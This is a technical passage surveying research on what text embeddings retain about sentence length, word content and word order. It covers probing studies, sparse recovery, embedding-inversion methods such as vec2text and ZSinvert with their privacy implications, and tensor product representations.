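Some crowding remained under pure repetition. Plain averaging can't explain this, so part of the effect may be due to length itself or to attention. However, repetition did little harm to search. When Gao and colleagues looked up a sentence among the repeated versions, the nearest neighbour was almost always the right one. When consecutive or random sentences were joined together, it was right about 70% of the time or less. The figure for consecutive sentences probably overstates the damage, because several of the joined texts contain the sentence being looked up, and finding a different one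 of them counts as an error.

For Liu and Shu's result, it makes little practical difference whether the cause is word count or the amount of content. People rarely write longer comments by repeating themselves, so the two rise together in ordinary text, and either would distort a comparison over time. The distinction matters more for the length test, where a probe could predict length correctly by detecting how varied a sentence is.

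Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, tried to hold meaning constant instead. Foland wanted to score summaries by how much meaning they keep for their size, which required an embedding that did not encode length. A language model wrote eight paraphrases of each of 490 paragraphs, some concise and some wordy. Foland then embedded the paragraphs and paraphrases, 4,410 texts in all, with a small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2. No number in the embedding had a correlation stronger than 0.45, in either direction, with a paraphrase's length relative to the original. The correlations centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and Foland concluded that no single number was likely to change the cosine similarity between embeddings much.

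That is a reasonable conclusion about single numbers, but the embedding as a whole may still contain information about length. In the model of averaged word vectors, no single number correlates with length, yet length can still be estimated from the norm. The correlations here also vary more than chance would explain. With this many texts, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of at most 0.05, so many positions probably vary slightly with length. A probe can combine these weak signals. For example, ten mutually uncorrelated numbers that each have a correlation of 0.2 with length would together explain 40% of its variation. Foland did not train a probe on the whole vector, which would settle the question for this encoder.

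## How much of the wording can be recovered from the vector?

Even a plain average of word vectors retains a lot of information about which words went into it. In Adi and colleagues' word-content test, where the probe has to decide whether a sentence contains a given word, every encoder clearly beat the 50% baseline. The averages with 100 and 300 numbers did exceptionally well and beat the LSTM autoencoders by a wide margin. This looks odd at first, since an autoencoder's training consists of making the original words recoverable. But only its own decoder has to recover them, and the two networks can settle on a format that a small classifier can't use. (An autoencoder in the 2018 study also got a low score on the 1,000-way test.)

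Larger vectors did not always improve accuracy. Accuracy for the averages dropped sharply above 300 numbers, with no significant difference between 750 and 1,000. Accuracy for the autoencoders rose up to 750 numbers and fell at 1,000, although their decoders were still getting better at reproducing the sentences. Adi and colleagues suggest that a decoder of that size has learned enough about English to fill in words by itself, so the encoder can record less.

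Accuracy also fell roughly linearly as sentences got longer for all the models that Adi and colleagues checked, though more slowly for the smaller autoencoders. Skip-thought vectors scored 79.7%, and 76.4% on permuted sentences, a much smaller drop than on the length test. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2017) re-examined the 2016 results in *Analysis of sentence embedding models using prediction tasks in natural language processing* and found that a word's frequency also affects how well an embedding encodes it. Part of that effect could come from the test itself, since a probe may learn to favour "yes" for very common words.

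### Why an average still holds its words

Individual words can still be detected in an average of twenty word vectors, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that each word has a random vector of d numbers with norm 1. When d is large, two such vectors are nearly at right angles, so their dot product is close to zero. Its standard deviation is 1/√d, or about 0.06 when d = 300.

Now take the dot product of some word's vector w with the average s of a sentence of n words:

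w·s = (w·w₁ + w·w₂ + … + w·wₙ) / n

If the sentence contains the word, one of these terms is w·w, which equals 1, so the word contributes 1/n to the result. All the other terms are small random numbers. If the sentence doesn't contain the word, all n terms are small random numbers. Their sum has a standard deviation of √n/√d, and dividing by n makes it 1/√(nd). A word that is in the sentence therefore stands out from the words that aren't by

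(1/n) / (1/√(nd)) = √(d/n)

standard deviations of the noise. (*A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) uses the term crosstalk for this kind of interference between stored items.)

With 300 numbers and 20 words, the dot product averages 0.05 for words in the sentence and zero for other words, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.013. The gap is 3.9 standard deviations. If we put a threshold halfway, at 0.025, and answer yes above it, we get a single yes-or-no question right about 97% of the time. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

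| Words in the sentence | 100 numbers | 300 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 87% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 76% | 89% | 99% |

Only the ratio of d to n matters here. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) reports the same dependence for sums of many random vectors. The calculation also agrees with the 2016 finding that accuracy falls with sentence length, but it shouldn't be used to predict the actual scores, because real word vectors aren't random. For example, if a sentence contains "castle", its vector will have a higher dot product with the vector for "palace", even if "palace" is absent.

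An accuracy of 97% is far from enough to list a sentence's words. Suppose someone had only the 300-number average for a 20-word sentence and tested every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary. The threshold would accept nearly all 20 correct words, along with about 1,300 wrong ones. Raising it until only about one wrong word was accepted would leave about eight of the correct words.

How hard the question is therefore depends on the number of candidates. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) gives a formula for the probability that a stored item gets a higher score than every wrong candidate. If we measure scores in standard deviations of the noise, and assume equal noise for right and wrong candidates, it becomes

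p = ∫ φ(x − √(d/n)) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here N is the number of candidates, φ is the bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that one wrong candidate scores below x. For 300 numbers and 20 words, p, the chance that the right word scores highest, is about 72% with 1,000 candidates and about 37% with 50,000. With the same vector, a yes-or-no question would identify the word 97% of the time. This is one reason not to compare scores on the paired word-content test directly with scores on the 1,000-way test. A trained probe can do better than a bare dot product, especially if it learns separate weights for each word.

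### Recovering all the words at once

The threshold method tests each word separately and treats the other nineteen as noise, even though they come from the same known vocabulary. A better method looks for a set of words that together account for the whole vector.

To set this up, give every word in the vocabulary an unknown weight x, so that

s = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + x_N v_N

where v₁ to v_N are the known word vectors. If the vectors have 300 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 words, this is a system of 300 equations with 50,000 unknowns, and it has infinitely many solutions. But we know something else about the right one. For a sentence of twenty different words, twenty of the weights are 1/20 and all the others are zero. A solution with so few non-zero weights is called sparse, and finding it is known as sparse recovery.

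The vector has plenty of room for this information. There are about 4 × 10⁷⁵ ways to choose twenty words from 50,000, so specifying one choice takes about 251 bits, while 300 numbers stored at 32 bits each take up 9,600 bits. The difficulty is finding the right choice, since nobody can try every combination.

The standard solution to this is basis pursuit. Of all the weights that reproduce s exactly, it chooses those with the smallest sum of absolute values. Computers can solve this problem efficiently, and most of the chosen weights tend to be exactly zero. A wrong word may resemble s by chance, but if it gets any weight, the weights on other words have to change to compensate, which usually makes the sum larger. Greedy methods instead pick the word that matches s best, subtract its contribution, and repeat with what is left. They are faster, but a wrong choice early on can lead to more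 wrong choices later.

For random vectors, *A Survey on Compressive Sensing* (Mousavi, Rezaee and Ayanzadeh, 2019) gives a number of dimensions that is sufficient for this to work. It grows in proportion to n·ln(eN/n), for n words from a vocabulary of N. Vocabulary size affects this quantity much less than sentence length does. For a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, doubling the vocabulary raises it by only 8%, while doubling the sentence length raises it by 84%.

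Summers-Stay, Sutor and Li (2018), in *Representing Sets as Summed Semantic Vectors*, measured how many words can be recovered in practice. They averaged word vectors of 300 numbers and used a dictionary of 100,000 words. Looking for the dictionary words nearest to the average recovered two. LASSO, a relative of basis pursuit that accepts a small error in the sum in return for fewer words, recovered five. Their own method recovered 36. It runs LASSO over a range of settings, collects all the words that get any weight, keeps the 300 with the highest weights, and solves the equations for those alone. 300 equations in 300 unknowns normally have just one solution, so the wrong words get a weight of zero as long as all the right ones are among the 300.

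More words can be recovered from a vector with more dimensions. With a dictionary of 10,000 words, one can in theory usually recover 11 words from a vector of 100 numbers, 41 from 300 and 97 from 600, and experiments matched this fairly well. For example, one can recover all 90 fruits on Wikipedia's list from a single vector of 600 numbers. Recovery was also easier when the words had related meanings. In one comparison with a much larger dictionary, about 20 words could be recovered when they were unrelated and more than 90 when they were related.

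That last result is a little surprising, because words with related meanings have similar vectors and ought to be easier to confuse. Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, found the same thing in real text. They added up the word vectors of movie reviews, with 50 to 1,600 dimensions each, and tried to recover the words by basis pursuit. Vectors trained on Amazon reviews needed half as many dimensions as random ones for nearly perfect recovery. But when they picked the words at random instead of taking them from a real review, the trained vectors did worse than random vectors of the same size.

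Their explanation is geometric. If the weights can't be negative, basis pursuit recovers the words from the sum whenever a flat surface (a hyperplane) passes through the vectors of all the words in the text and leaves the vectors of all other words in the vocabulary on the same side. Training moves the vectors of words that occur together closer to each other and away from the rest, so such a surface is more likely to exist for the words of a real review than for a random collection.

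In *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings* (Khodak, 2018), word2vec and GloVe vectors worked well only after rescaling to norm 1, and greedy methods sometimes did poorly. Recovery also requires the exact word vectors that were averaged, and it produces a set of words without their order.

Longer texts remain a problem for any vector of fixed size. In *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval*, Luan, Eisenstein and colleagues (2020) studied search systems that rank documents by the words they share with a query. They showed that randomly compressing the documents into vectors preserves the ranking with high probability if the vector size grows in proportion to the number of different words in the longest document. A smaller vector may be enough, but in practice the size they needed also grew with document length. When they searched three million candidate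 passages for the one that contained a query, a neural encoder based on BERT did worse than BM25, a classic word-matching method, particularly on long passages.

### Why did the larger averages do worse?

Adi and colleagues reported in 2016 that their probes became less accurate when the averaged vectors grew from 300 to 1,000 numbers, but they did not explain the drop. It is hard to explain because, according to the dot-product calculation, a word should be easier to recognise in a larger vector, and both Summers-Stay and colleagues and Arora and colleagues recovered more from larger vectors.

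The drop may reflect difficulty in training the probe. The probe receives the two vectors joined end to end, not their dot product, so it has to learn something like a position-by-position product. Its hidden layer is as wide as the input, so going from 300 to 1,000 numbers per vector increases the layer's weights from 360,000 to 4 million, while the number of training examples stays at 300,000. Adi and colleagues also used the same learning rate and dropout at every size, and settings that work for a small probe may well fail for a larger one. However, the word-order probes had even wider inputs, and they did best on the autoencoders with 1,000 numbers per vector. Width alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, though it could matter more for averages than for LSTM states.

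The word vectors could also be the cause. Adi and colleagues trained them on only a million sentences, which may be too little text for vectors of 1,000 numbers. This would be a problem if the vectors varied mostly along a few directions, because the d in the formula stands for the number of directions in which words differ. It wouldn't matter if the vectors stayed random, since random vectors work well. For accuracy to fall, though, the larger vectors would need to have fewer useful directions than the smaller ones. It wouldn't be enough for the extra dimensions to add nothing. Differences in norm could also contribute, because a word with a short vector adds little to the average, and Khodak's results show that this can interfere with recovery.

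There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations. Running basis pursuit on the 2016 averages would help to decide between them. If it recovered the words from the larger vectors, the drop would be due to the probe. Without that test, the drop is only weak evidence that larger averages contain less information about their words. The same doubt applies to the autoencoders' drop at 1,000 numbers. Adi and colleagues proposed an explanation involving the decoder but did not test it.

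### From words to whole texts

Basis pursuit doesn't work directly on a transformer, because its token vectors change with the context. Researchers instead train a decoder to recover the text from the embedding, an approach known as embedding inversion. Much of the interest in it comes from privacy, because companies often store embeddings in third-party databases on the assumption that nobody can recover the original text.

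Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this assumption is unsafe. Their method, vec2text, assumes that an attacker has the embedding and can run the encoder on any text. It works as follows:

1. A language model, trained on millions of texts and their embeddings, turns the embedding into a first guess at the text.
2. The encoder embeds the guess.
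3. A second model gets the target embedding, the embedding of the guess, the difference between the two, and the guess itself, and produces a corrected text.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to 50 times.

The strongest version uses a form of beam search. In each round, the program keeps several candidate texts and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

One example is a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name but put the birth on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. The second had the right month and year but the wrong day and town. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact. The embedding seems to retain some information even about the comma, although the cosine between the third guess and the target was already 0.99.

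Morris and colleagues tested the method on 32-token Wikipedia passages, using GTR-base, a transformer encoder for search that produces 768 numbers. None of the first guesses matched the passage exactly. After 50 rounds of correction, 40.6% did, and with beam search, 92.0% did. For OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the method at best recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens exactly, and 8.0% of texts of about 81 tokens. Even the longer reconstructions contained most of the right words, though. The method recovered frequent words more often than rare ones. In a set of clinical notes, it recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the notes exactly.

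Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the main experiment with the released models and recovered 94.0% of the 32-token passages exactly, slightly more than in the original study. For longer texts, they recovered 8.1% exactly, against 8.0% originally. They could not properly repeat the test of ada-002 on short texts because the model trained for 32 tokens was never released. The available model, made for texts of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of the short texts exactly, against 60.9% in the original study.

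Exact recovery seems to depend on very small details of the vector. Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to each number in the vector. At one noise level, search quality fell by only about 2%, but the reconstructions' BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences match the original, dropped to 13% of its former value. Seputis and colleagues got a similar result by storing each number with only 8 bits. On one collection, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0 and search was unaffected. The wording may still have been in the vector, since the decoder was trained on clean embeddings and one trained on noisy ones might do better.

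A different method is less sensitive to such noise. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, which avoids training a new decoder for every encoder. Vec2text needs about five million pairs of texts and embeddings to train each decoder. At each step of ZSinvert's search, an ordinary language model proposes likely next tokens, and the program keeps the 30 partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. It then prompts the language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. Finally, a correction model combines the attempts into one text. This model needs training only once, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on attempts to invert a single encoder.

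ZSinvert is meant to find out what a text is about, which rarely requires getting every word right. On four encoders, its reconstructions had F1 scores between 50 and 60 out of 100. F1 combines the share of reconstructed words that are right with the share of original words that appear in the reconstruction. The method also worked on embeddings with enough noise to badly damage vec2text's reconstructions. When Zhang and colleagues used it on emails from Enron, a language model judged that more than 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original.

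### How much does the decoder supply?

A decoder that has learned English doesn't have to get every word from the vector. If a text starts with "What are the symptoms of", the vector only has to supply the name of the disease, and perhaps not all of its letters. Zhang and colleagues point out that inversion is practical partly because only a small part of the vocabulary is likely to follow any given beginning. The rate of exact recovery therefore depends on both what the vector retains and what the decoder can guess.

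The most recent results come from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026), in which Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text models for GTR-base and two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They tested each model on 800 texts from each of five categories, all between 60 and 80 characters long. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

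| Kind of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

These scores are much lower than the 92% from 2023, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction, used no beam search, and tested on texts from different sources than the decoders' training data. GTR-base, the encoder behind the 92%, had the lowest scores of the three in every category. Its vectors are also the shortest (768 numbers, against 1,024 for Mistral's encoder and 1,536 for OpenAI's), but the encoders differ in so many other ways that we can learn little from this comparison about the effect of vector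 length.

The same encoder and decoder recovered almost five times as many health-related instructions as pieces of code. The health-related instructions are prompts that people might type into a chatbot, and many follow the same few patterns, so a decoder can guess much of each one. Code is full of punctuation and names that are harder to guess. The paraphrases are consistent with this explanation, since they have roughly the same meaning as the general instructions but less usual wording, and fewer of them were recovered exactly. Elaasar and Lopes call predictable wording a possible explanation because they did not test whether the embeddings of some categories also contain less detail.

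ZSinvert provides more direct evidence of what a decoder can add. Its correction model receives only earlier attempts at the text, never the target embedding, but it raised the F1 score for GTR from 32 to 54, while the cosine similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the target embedding fell from 0.94 to 0.87. The extra words must therefore have come from the model's training on how attempts differ from originals.

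But knowledge of language can't fully explain the recovery either. Seputis and colleagues tried vec2text on leaked passwords, which have little grammar or meaning for a decoder to rely on. From ada-002 embeddings, it exactly recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "sandy13", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Some of the hard passwords contain ordinary words, but nobody would guess many of them without information from the vector. The method recovered no passwords from GTR-base embeddings. Seputis and colleagues could not explain this, but they suggest that the decoder's smaller training set may be the reason.

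Morris and colleagues also found that the method relies heavily on feedback from the encoder. When the correction model could compare its guess's embedding with the target, it recovered 52.0% of the texts exactly after 50 rounds without beam search. A version without this feedback recovered 4.2%. The quality of the first guess hardly mattered. After 20 rounds, the method recovered 50.0% of the texts exactly when it started from random tokens and 51.6% when it started from the trained model's guess.

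It would help to know how well a decoder does with no embedding, or with the embedding of another text, but Elaasar and Lopes note that they did not test this. Such a decoder would probably produce almost no exact matches, because a whole sentence is very hard to guess blind. Even so, a decoder could still supply most of the words once the vector had narrowed down the topic. Changing the decoder while keeping the encoder the same is more informative. For short texts embedded with ada-002, the decoder made for 32 tokens recovered 60.9% exactly, while the one made for longer texts recovered 4.8%. Someone who had tried only the second decoder could easily have concluded that the exact wording was missing from the vectors.

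## Does the vector record word order, or is order guessed from the words?

An average of word vectors is the same whatever order the words are in, so it can't record which word came first. Yet averaged word vectors scored 70% on the 2016 word-order test, where guessing gives 50%. The best LSTM autoencoder, with vectors of 1,000 numbers, scored 91%. Since the averages got almost halfway from 50% to 91% without recording order, part of the LSTM's score may not come from order recorded in its vectors either.

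### What the two words give away

Adi and colleagues suspected that the probes were relying on common patterns of English, since some words tend to come before others. To check, they retrained and tested the probes on the two word vectors alone, without the sentence embedding. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points with the word vectors used to make the averaged embeddings, but it fell much more with those from the LSTM autoencoders. The words alone therefore account for most of the averaged embeddings' 70% accuracy, while the LSTM embeddings supplied a lot of information that the words did not.

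The order of some pairs is easy to guess from the words alone. "The" and "old" usually come before a noun, and "she" usually comes before a verb. The order of other pairs, such as "rain" and "palace", is hard to guess. A probe would reach 67% accuracy if it always got a third of the pairs right and guessed at random on the rest.

The averaged embedding can add a few points of accuracy on the word-order test without recording order, because it depends on which other words are in the sentence. Adi and colleagues suggest that the presence of certain words may go along with certain orders. For example, "she" comes before "is" in "She is here." and after it in "Is she here?", and the averages differ because one sentence has a full stop and the other has a question mark.

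A good language model can guess much more than this. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) tested how well GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, predicted the next word of a text without being given the order of the words just before it. GPT-2 could infer their order well enough to lose little accuracy.

The small probes of 2016 were far worse than GPT-2 at guessing word order. A larger probe with more training examples might well score above 70% on averaged vectors of natural text, even though the vectors would contain no extra information about order. Embedding inversion has the same problem. A decoder that rebuilds a passage exactly has to get the order right, but it may work out some of that order from the words.

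### Scrambled and balanced sentences

A better test uses sentences whose word order can't be guessed from the words. Adi and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of each sentence and repeated their tests with the same encoders. On the word-order test, the averaged vectors fell to chance accuracy, while the LSTM autoencoders did almost as well as on normal sentences.

Chance is exactly what an order-blind vector must score here. Let p be the probability that the first word of the pair came first, given everything in the probe's input. The best possible probe answers yes whenever p is above one half, so its accuracy is the average of

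max(p, 1 − p)

over all pairs. In natural text, p is close to 0 or 1 for many pairs, and the average is well above 50%. But if the vector depends only on which words are in the sentence, the input contains nothing else that could help, and a random shuffle is equally likely to put either word first. This makes p one half for every pair, so the expected accuracy is 50%. A larger probe or more training data can't change that. If an encoder does better than chance on permuted sentences, its vectors must contain some information about order.

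The LSTM's accuracy dropped slightly on permuted sentences. Adi and colleagues suggest that the encoder may rely a little on normal word order, or that the test might be harder when the words themselves give no clue to their order. The decoder's performance dropped much more. For the autoencoder with 1,000-number vectors, the BLEU score of the rebuilt sentences fell from 32.5 to 8.2. Most of what the autoencoder had learned about English therefore seems to have been in the decoder, which researchers discard. The encoder had learned to store sequences of words fairly well, whether or not they formed English sentences.

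Skip-thought vectors were more sensitive to scrambling:

| Test | Normal sentences | Permuted sentences | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 82.1% | 68.2% | 13.9 |
| Word content | 79.7% | 76.4% | 3.3 |
| Word order | 81.1% | 76.5% | 4.6 |

Adi and colleagues conclude that the skip-thought encoder, unlike the autoencoder, is specialised for natural text. The length scores are the best evidence for this, because scrambling changes neither the words nor their number. The 4.6-point drop in word-order accuracy is harder to interpret, because on normal sentences the probe can combine order information in the vector with guesses from the words. Its score would therefore probably fall on permuted sentences even if the encoder handled both kinds equally well. But guessing can't explain the 76.5% accuracy on permuted sentences, so skip-thought vectors do record a good deal about word order,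 even for strings of words unlike the books used in training.

Nobody needs embeddings of scrambled text, so a more useful test would use grammatical sentences whose words give no clue to their order. Ettinger and colleagues tried this in 2018 with generated sentences such as "the student called the man". The probe had to decide whether a given noun came before a given verb and, in a separate test, whether the noun was the one doing the action. All the embeddings had 2,400 numbers, and each probe had 4,000 training examples.

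| Encoder | Word order | Who did the action |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 55.0% | 51.3% |
| LSTM autoencoder for noisy sentences | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Skip-thought, forward only | 93.2% | 62.3% |
| Skip-thought, both directions | 88.7% | 63.2% |
| InferSent | 86.4% | 50.1% |

(InferSent is the encoder that Conneau and colleagues trained on labelled inference pairs in 2017.)

The averages scored 55% on word order, where chance is 50%. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the difference to a very slight bias from using only noun-verb pairs. For example, in "the men were sleeping" the only noun has to come before the verb, and an average can show that there is no other noun. The score is still much closer to chance than the 70% from 2016, so the high scores of the other encoders are good evidence that their vectors record word order.

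Word order alone does not determine who did what, since "the professor helped the student" and "the student was helped by the professor" describe the same event with the nouns in opposite places. InferSent's probe identified the order correctly 86.4% of the time but did no better than chance at identifying who performed the action. Skip-thought vectors scored 91% on a test of this kind in 2016, the one with "school", but only 62% to 63% with stricter controls.

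Another way to prevent guessing is to use sentences that contain the same words but differ in meaning. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018) describes a large set of comparisons, such as "X is more Y than Z" and "Z is more Y than X", in which the two sentences lead to opposite conclusions. The average of the word vectors is the same for both sentences, so any classifier that relies on it must perform at chance.

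### How one vector can hold an order

A recurrent network can record order because it treats each word differently depending on how many words come after it. The gates of an LSTM make this hard to follow, but a simpler, linear network shows the principle. At each step, it multiplies the old hidden state by a fixed matrix A and adds the next word vector:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + wₜ

If the state starts at zero, then after n words it is

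hₙ = Aⁿ⁻¹w₁ + Aⁿ⁻²w₂ + … + A wₙ₋₁ + wₙ

The network multiplies each word's vector by A once for every later word, so the power of A marks the word's position. If A is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the result is a plain sum and the order is lost.

For example, suppose "dogs" has the vector (3, 1), "bark" has the vector (1, 4), and A rotates every vector by a quarter turn, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). For "dogs bark", the network rotates (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and adds (1, 4), which gives (0, 7). For "bark dogs", it rotates (1, 4) to (−4, 1) and adds (3, 1), which gives (−1, 2). The average of the two word vectors is (2, 2.5) in both cases.

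In a longer sentence, exchanging the words at positions i and j changes the final state by

(Aⁿ⁻ⁱ − Aⁿ⁻ʲ)(wᵢ − wⱼ)

The change is small if the two words have similar vectors, or if the two powers of A do nearly the same thing. Suppose that A turns vectors by only a few degrees. Consecutive powers then differ very little, and the order of two neighbouring words is harder to detect than the order of two words ten places apart. If A also shrinks vectors, the earliest words fade. (The 2016 autoencoders processed each sentence backwards, so in their case the fading words would be those at the end of the sentence.)

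In their 2017 re-analysis, Adi and colleagues found that the distance between two words affects how well an embedding encodes their order. Distance could also matter because it affects how easy the order is to guess. English has firm rules for neighbouring words such as "the palace" and looser ones for words far apart. On natural text, the two effects could work against each other, and separating them would require permuted sentences.

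The linear network is a special case of a more general scheme, in which every position has its own matrix:

s = M₁w₁ + M₂w₂ + … + Mₙwₙ

The vector s records order as long as the matrices differ. Simply adding a position marker to each word doesn't work. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) explains that a transformer such as BERT does not inherently represent word order. It gets this information from position embeddings, which are vectors that stand for the first place, the second place and so on. If a model added position vectors p₁ and p₂ to two word vectors w₁ and w₂ and then averaged, the result would be (w₁ + w₂ + p₁ + p₂)/2 whichever word came first. For the average to record order, the layers in between have to combine word and position in a way that is more like multiplication.

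A tensor product representation is the explicit version of this. To build one, multiply every number in a word's vector by every number in its position's vector, which gives a small table, and add up the tables for all the words. Let the first position be (1, 0) and the second (1, 1). With the same word vectors as before, "dogs bark" gives

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
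| Row 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

or (4, 1, 5, 4) when written as one vector. "Bark dogs" gives (4, 3, 5, 1).

To find out which word came first, we take the dot product of each row of the table with (1, −1), a vector whose dot product is 1 with the first position's vector and 0 with the second's. For "dogs bark", this gives 4 − 1 = 3 and 5 − 4 = 1, and (3, 1) is the vector for "dogs". For "bark dogs", it gives (1, 4), the vector for "bark". This step, called unbinding, uses only addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so a linear probe can do it.

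Exact unbinding requires each position vector to have at least as many numbers as there are positions, so the table grows with sentence length. For 20 positions and word vectors of 300 numbers, it would have at least 6,000 numbers. Most embeddings are much smaller, so if they use this structure they must compress it, and the words will interfere with each other to some extent.

### Does this structure occur in real encoders?

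Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested how well tensor products describe the vectors of actual networks. They trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers until the networks made no mistakes. They fitted a tensor product, followed by one linear map, to each encoder's final state. On average, the fit explained 94% of the variation in the states. When they gave the decoder the fitted vector in place of the real one, it produced the right sequence 99.97% of the time.

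They also tested three recent text embedding models, ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". The fit explained over 90% of the variation for each of them. It explained over 60% for the last-token states of three ordinary language models, which weren't trained to represent sentences.

A tensor product can fit a sentence vector well even if the vector doesn't record order, because a plain sum of word vectors is a tensor product in which every position has the same vector. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) reports that a version without positions fitted badly for networks that copied digit sequences, but fitted nearly as well as the versions with positions for InferSent, skip-thought and two other sentence encoders. Yet Ettinger and colleagues' probes detected word order in InferSent and skip-thought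 vectors with 86% to 93% accuracy. Order apparently accounts for only a small part of how these vectors vary, but enough for a probe to detect.

The probes in the 2026 study are therefore more informative than the fit. Zhang and McCoy built linear probes from the fitted structure by undoing the linear map, unbinding one position and comparing the result with the vector for each possible word. These probes largely matched the accuracy of probes trained in the usual way. On the sentences, both kinds identified the subject, verb and object with high accuracy.

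This is good evidence that the embedding models record order, at least in very simple sentences. The subject and object came from the same list of 77 occupations, so "the actor will see the chef" was no more likely than "the chef will see the actor". If the vector didn't record order, a probe could at best narrow the subject down to two occupations and guess, and it would be right about half the time. But all the sentences had the same form, so the experiment can't show whether the models recorded the words' positions or their grammatical roles.

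The copying networks also show that a linear probe can miss information the vector contains. Linear probes, whether trained or built from the structure, did noticeably worse for some positions in the LSTMs and in GRUs, a simpler kind of gated network. The information must have been there, because the decoders copied every sequence perfectly.

### Shuffled text and recent encoders

Another way to test for order is to shuffle a text and measure how far its embedding moves. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, cut texts into blocks of eight, four, two or one words and shuffled the blocks, with smaller blocks giving more disorder. They then measured the cosine similarity between the average token vectors before and after shuffling. For T5, a transformer from Google, it fell from 0.906 with blocks of eight to 0.729 with single words. For BERT, it fell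 from 0.890 to 0.724. The averaged states of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, moved less.

For comparison, Du and Ma averaged T5's input vectors, which don't depend on context. The cosine between the averages for the original and shuffled text stayed at about 0.90 however finely the text was shuffled. It should have been 1, because reordering the words can't change the average of these vectors. Something besides the order must have changed, perhaps how the software split the shuffled text into tokens or cut it off at a maximum length. The same problem could explain part of the drop for T5 and BERT, so the fall from about 0.9 to 0.73 is better evidence of sensitivity to order than the full drop from 1.

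*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* found that language models trained on shuffled text still had some information about word order. One reason was that the words were shuffled before they were split into tokens, so the tokens within each word stayed in their normal order. The 2016 tests avoided this problem by using whole words, but anyone repeating them on a transformer should not test the order of two tokens from the same word.

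In another experiment, Du and Ma kept only the 32 of 512 directions in which T5's vectors varied most. The cosine between the original and fully shuffled text then rose from 0.777 to 0.966, so shuffling the words barely changed the vectors. Much of the order information must have been in directions with less variation. This agrees with the 2018 finding that a version without positions fits sentence encoders nearly as well as one with them. Compressing embeddings this way to save space could therefore remove order information while keeping most of what distinguishes one text from another.

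In *ReverseEOL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the word order of texts, aiming to get better embeddings from language models not trained to produce them. "The little dog is chasing a cat" became "cat a chasing is dog little The". These models process each word using only the words before it, so reversing the text lets them use the words that originally came after. To get the embedding, they asked the model to sum up the text in one word and took its internal state at that point.

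With LLaMA-2-7B, the forward embeddings scored 74.9 on tests of sentence similarity and the reversed ones 71.3. Randomly shuffled text did considerably worse. Averaging the forward and reversed embeddings raised the score to 78.7, more than averaging two forward embeddings from different prompts. Lin and colleagues also compared which texts each set of embeddings treated as similar, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was above 0.9 when only the prompt changed, and markedly lower when the text was reversed. Word order therefore affects these embeddings, even though reversing it lowers the similarity test score by only 3.6 points. The test compares reversed texts with other reversed texts, which helps explain why the loss is so small.

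Similarity scores can also barely change when only one of the two texts is shuffled. *Out of Order* (2020) tested transformers trained to rate the similarity of sentence pairs, giving them one normal sentence and one shuffled one. The correlation between their ratings and people's ratings of the original pairs fell only from 89.67 to 87.80. These models processed both sentences together instead of embedding each separately, but the result shows how little similarity ratings may depend on word order.

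### Why a changed cosine is not a record of order

A lower cosine after shuffling shows that the encoder is sensitive to order, but not that a probe can recover the order from the vector. An encoder could average the word vectors and then add noise generated from a hash of the exact text. Every ordering would get its own vector, and the cosine between two orderings could be as low as we like. But the noise for one sentence wouldn't help a probe predict the noise for another, so the probe couldn't learn a rule that works on new sentences.

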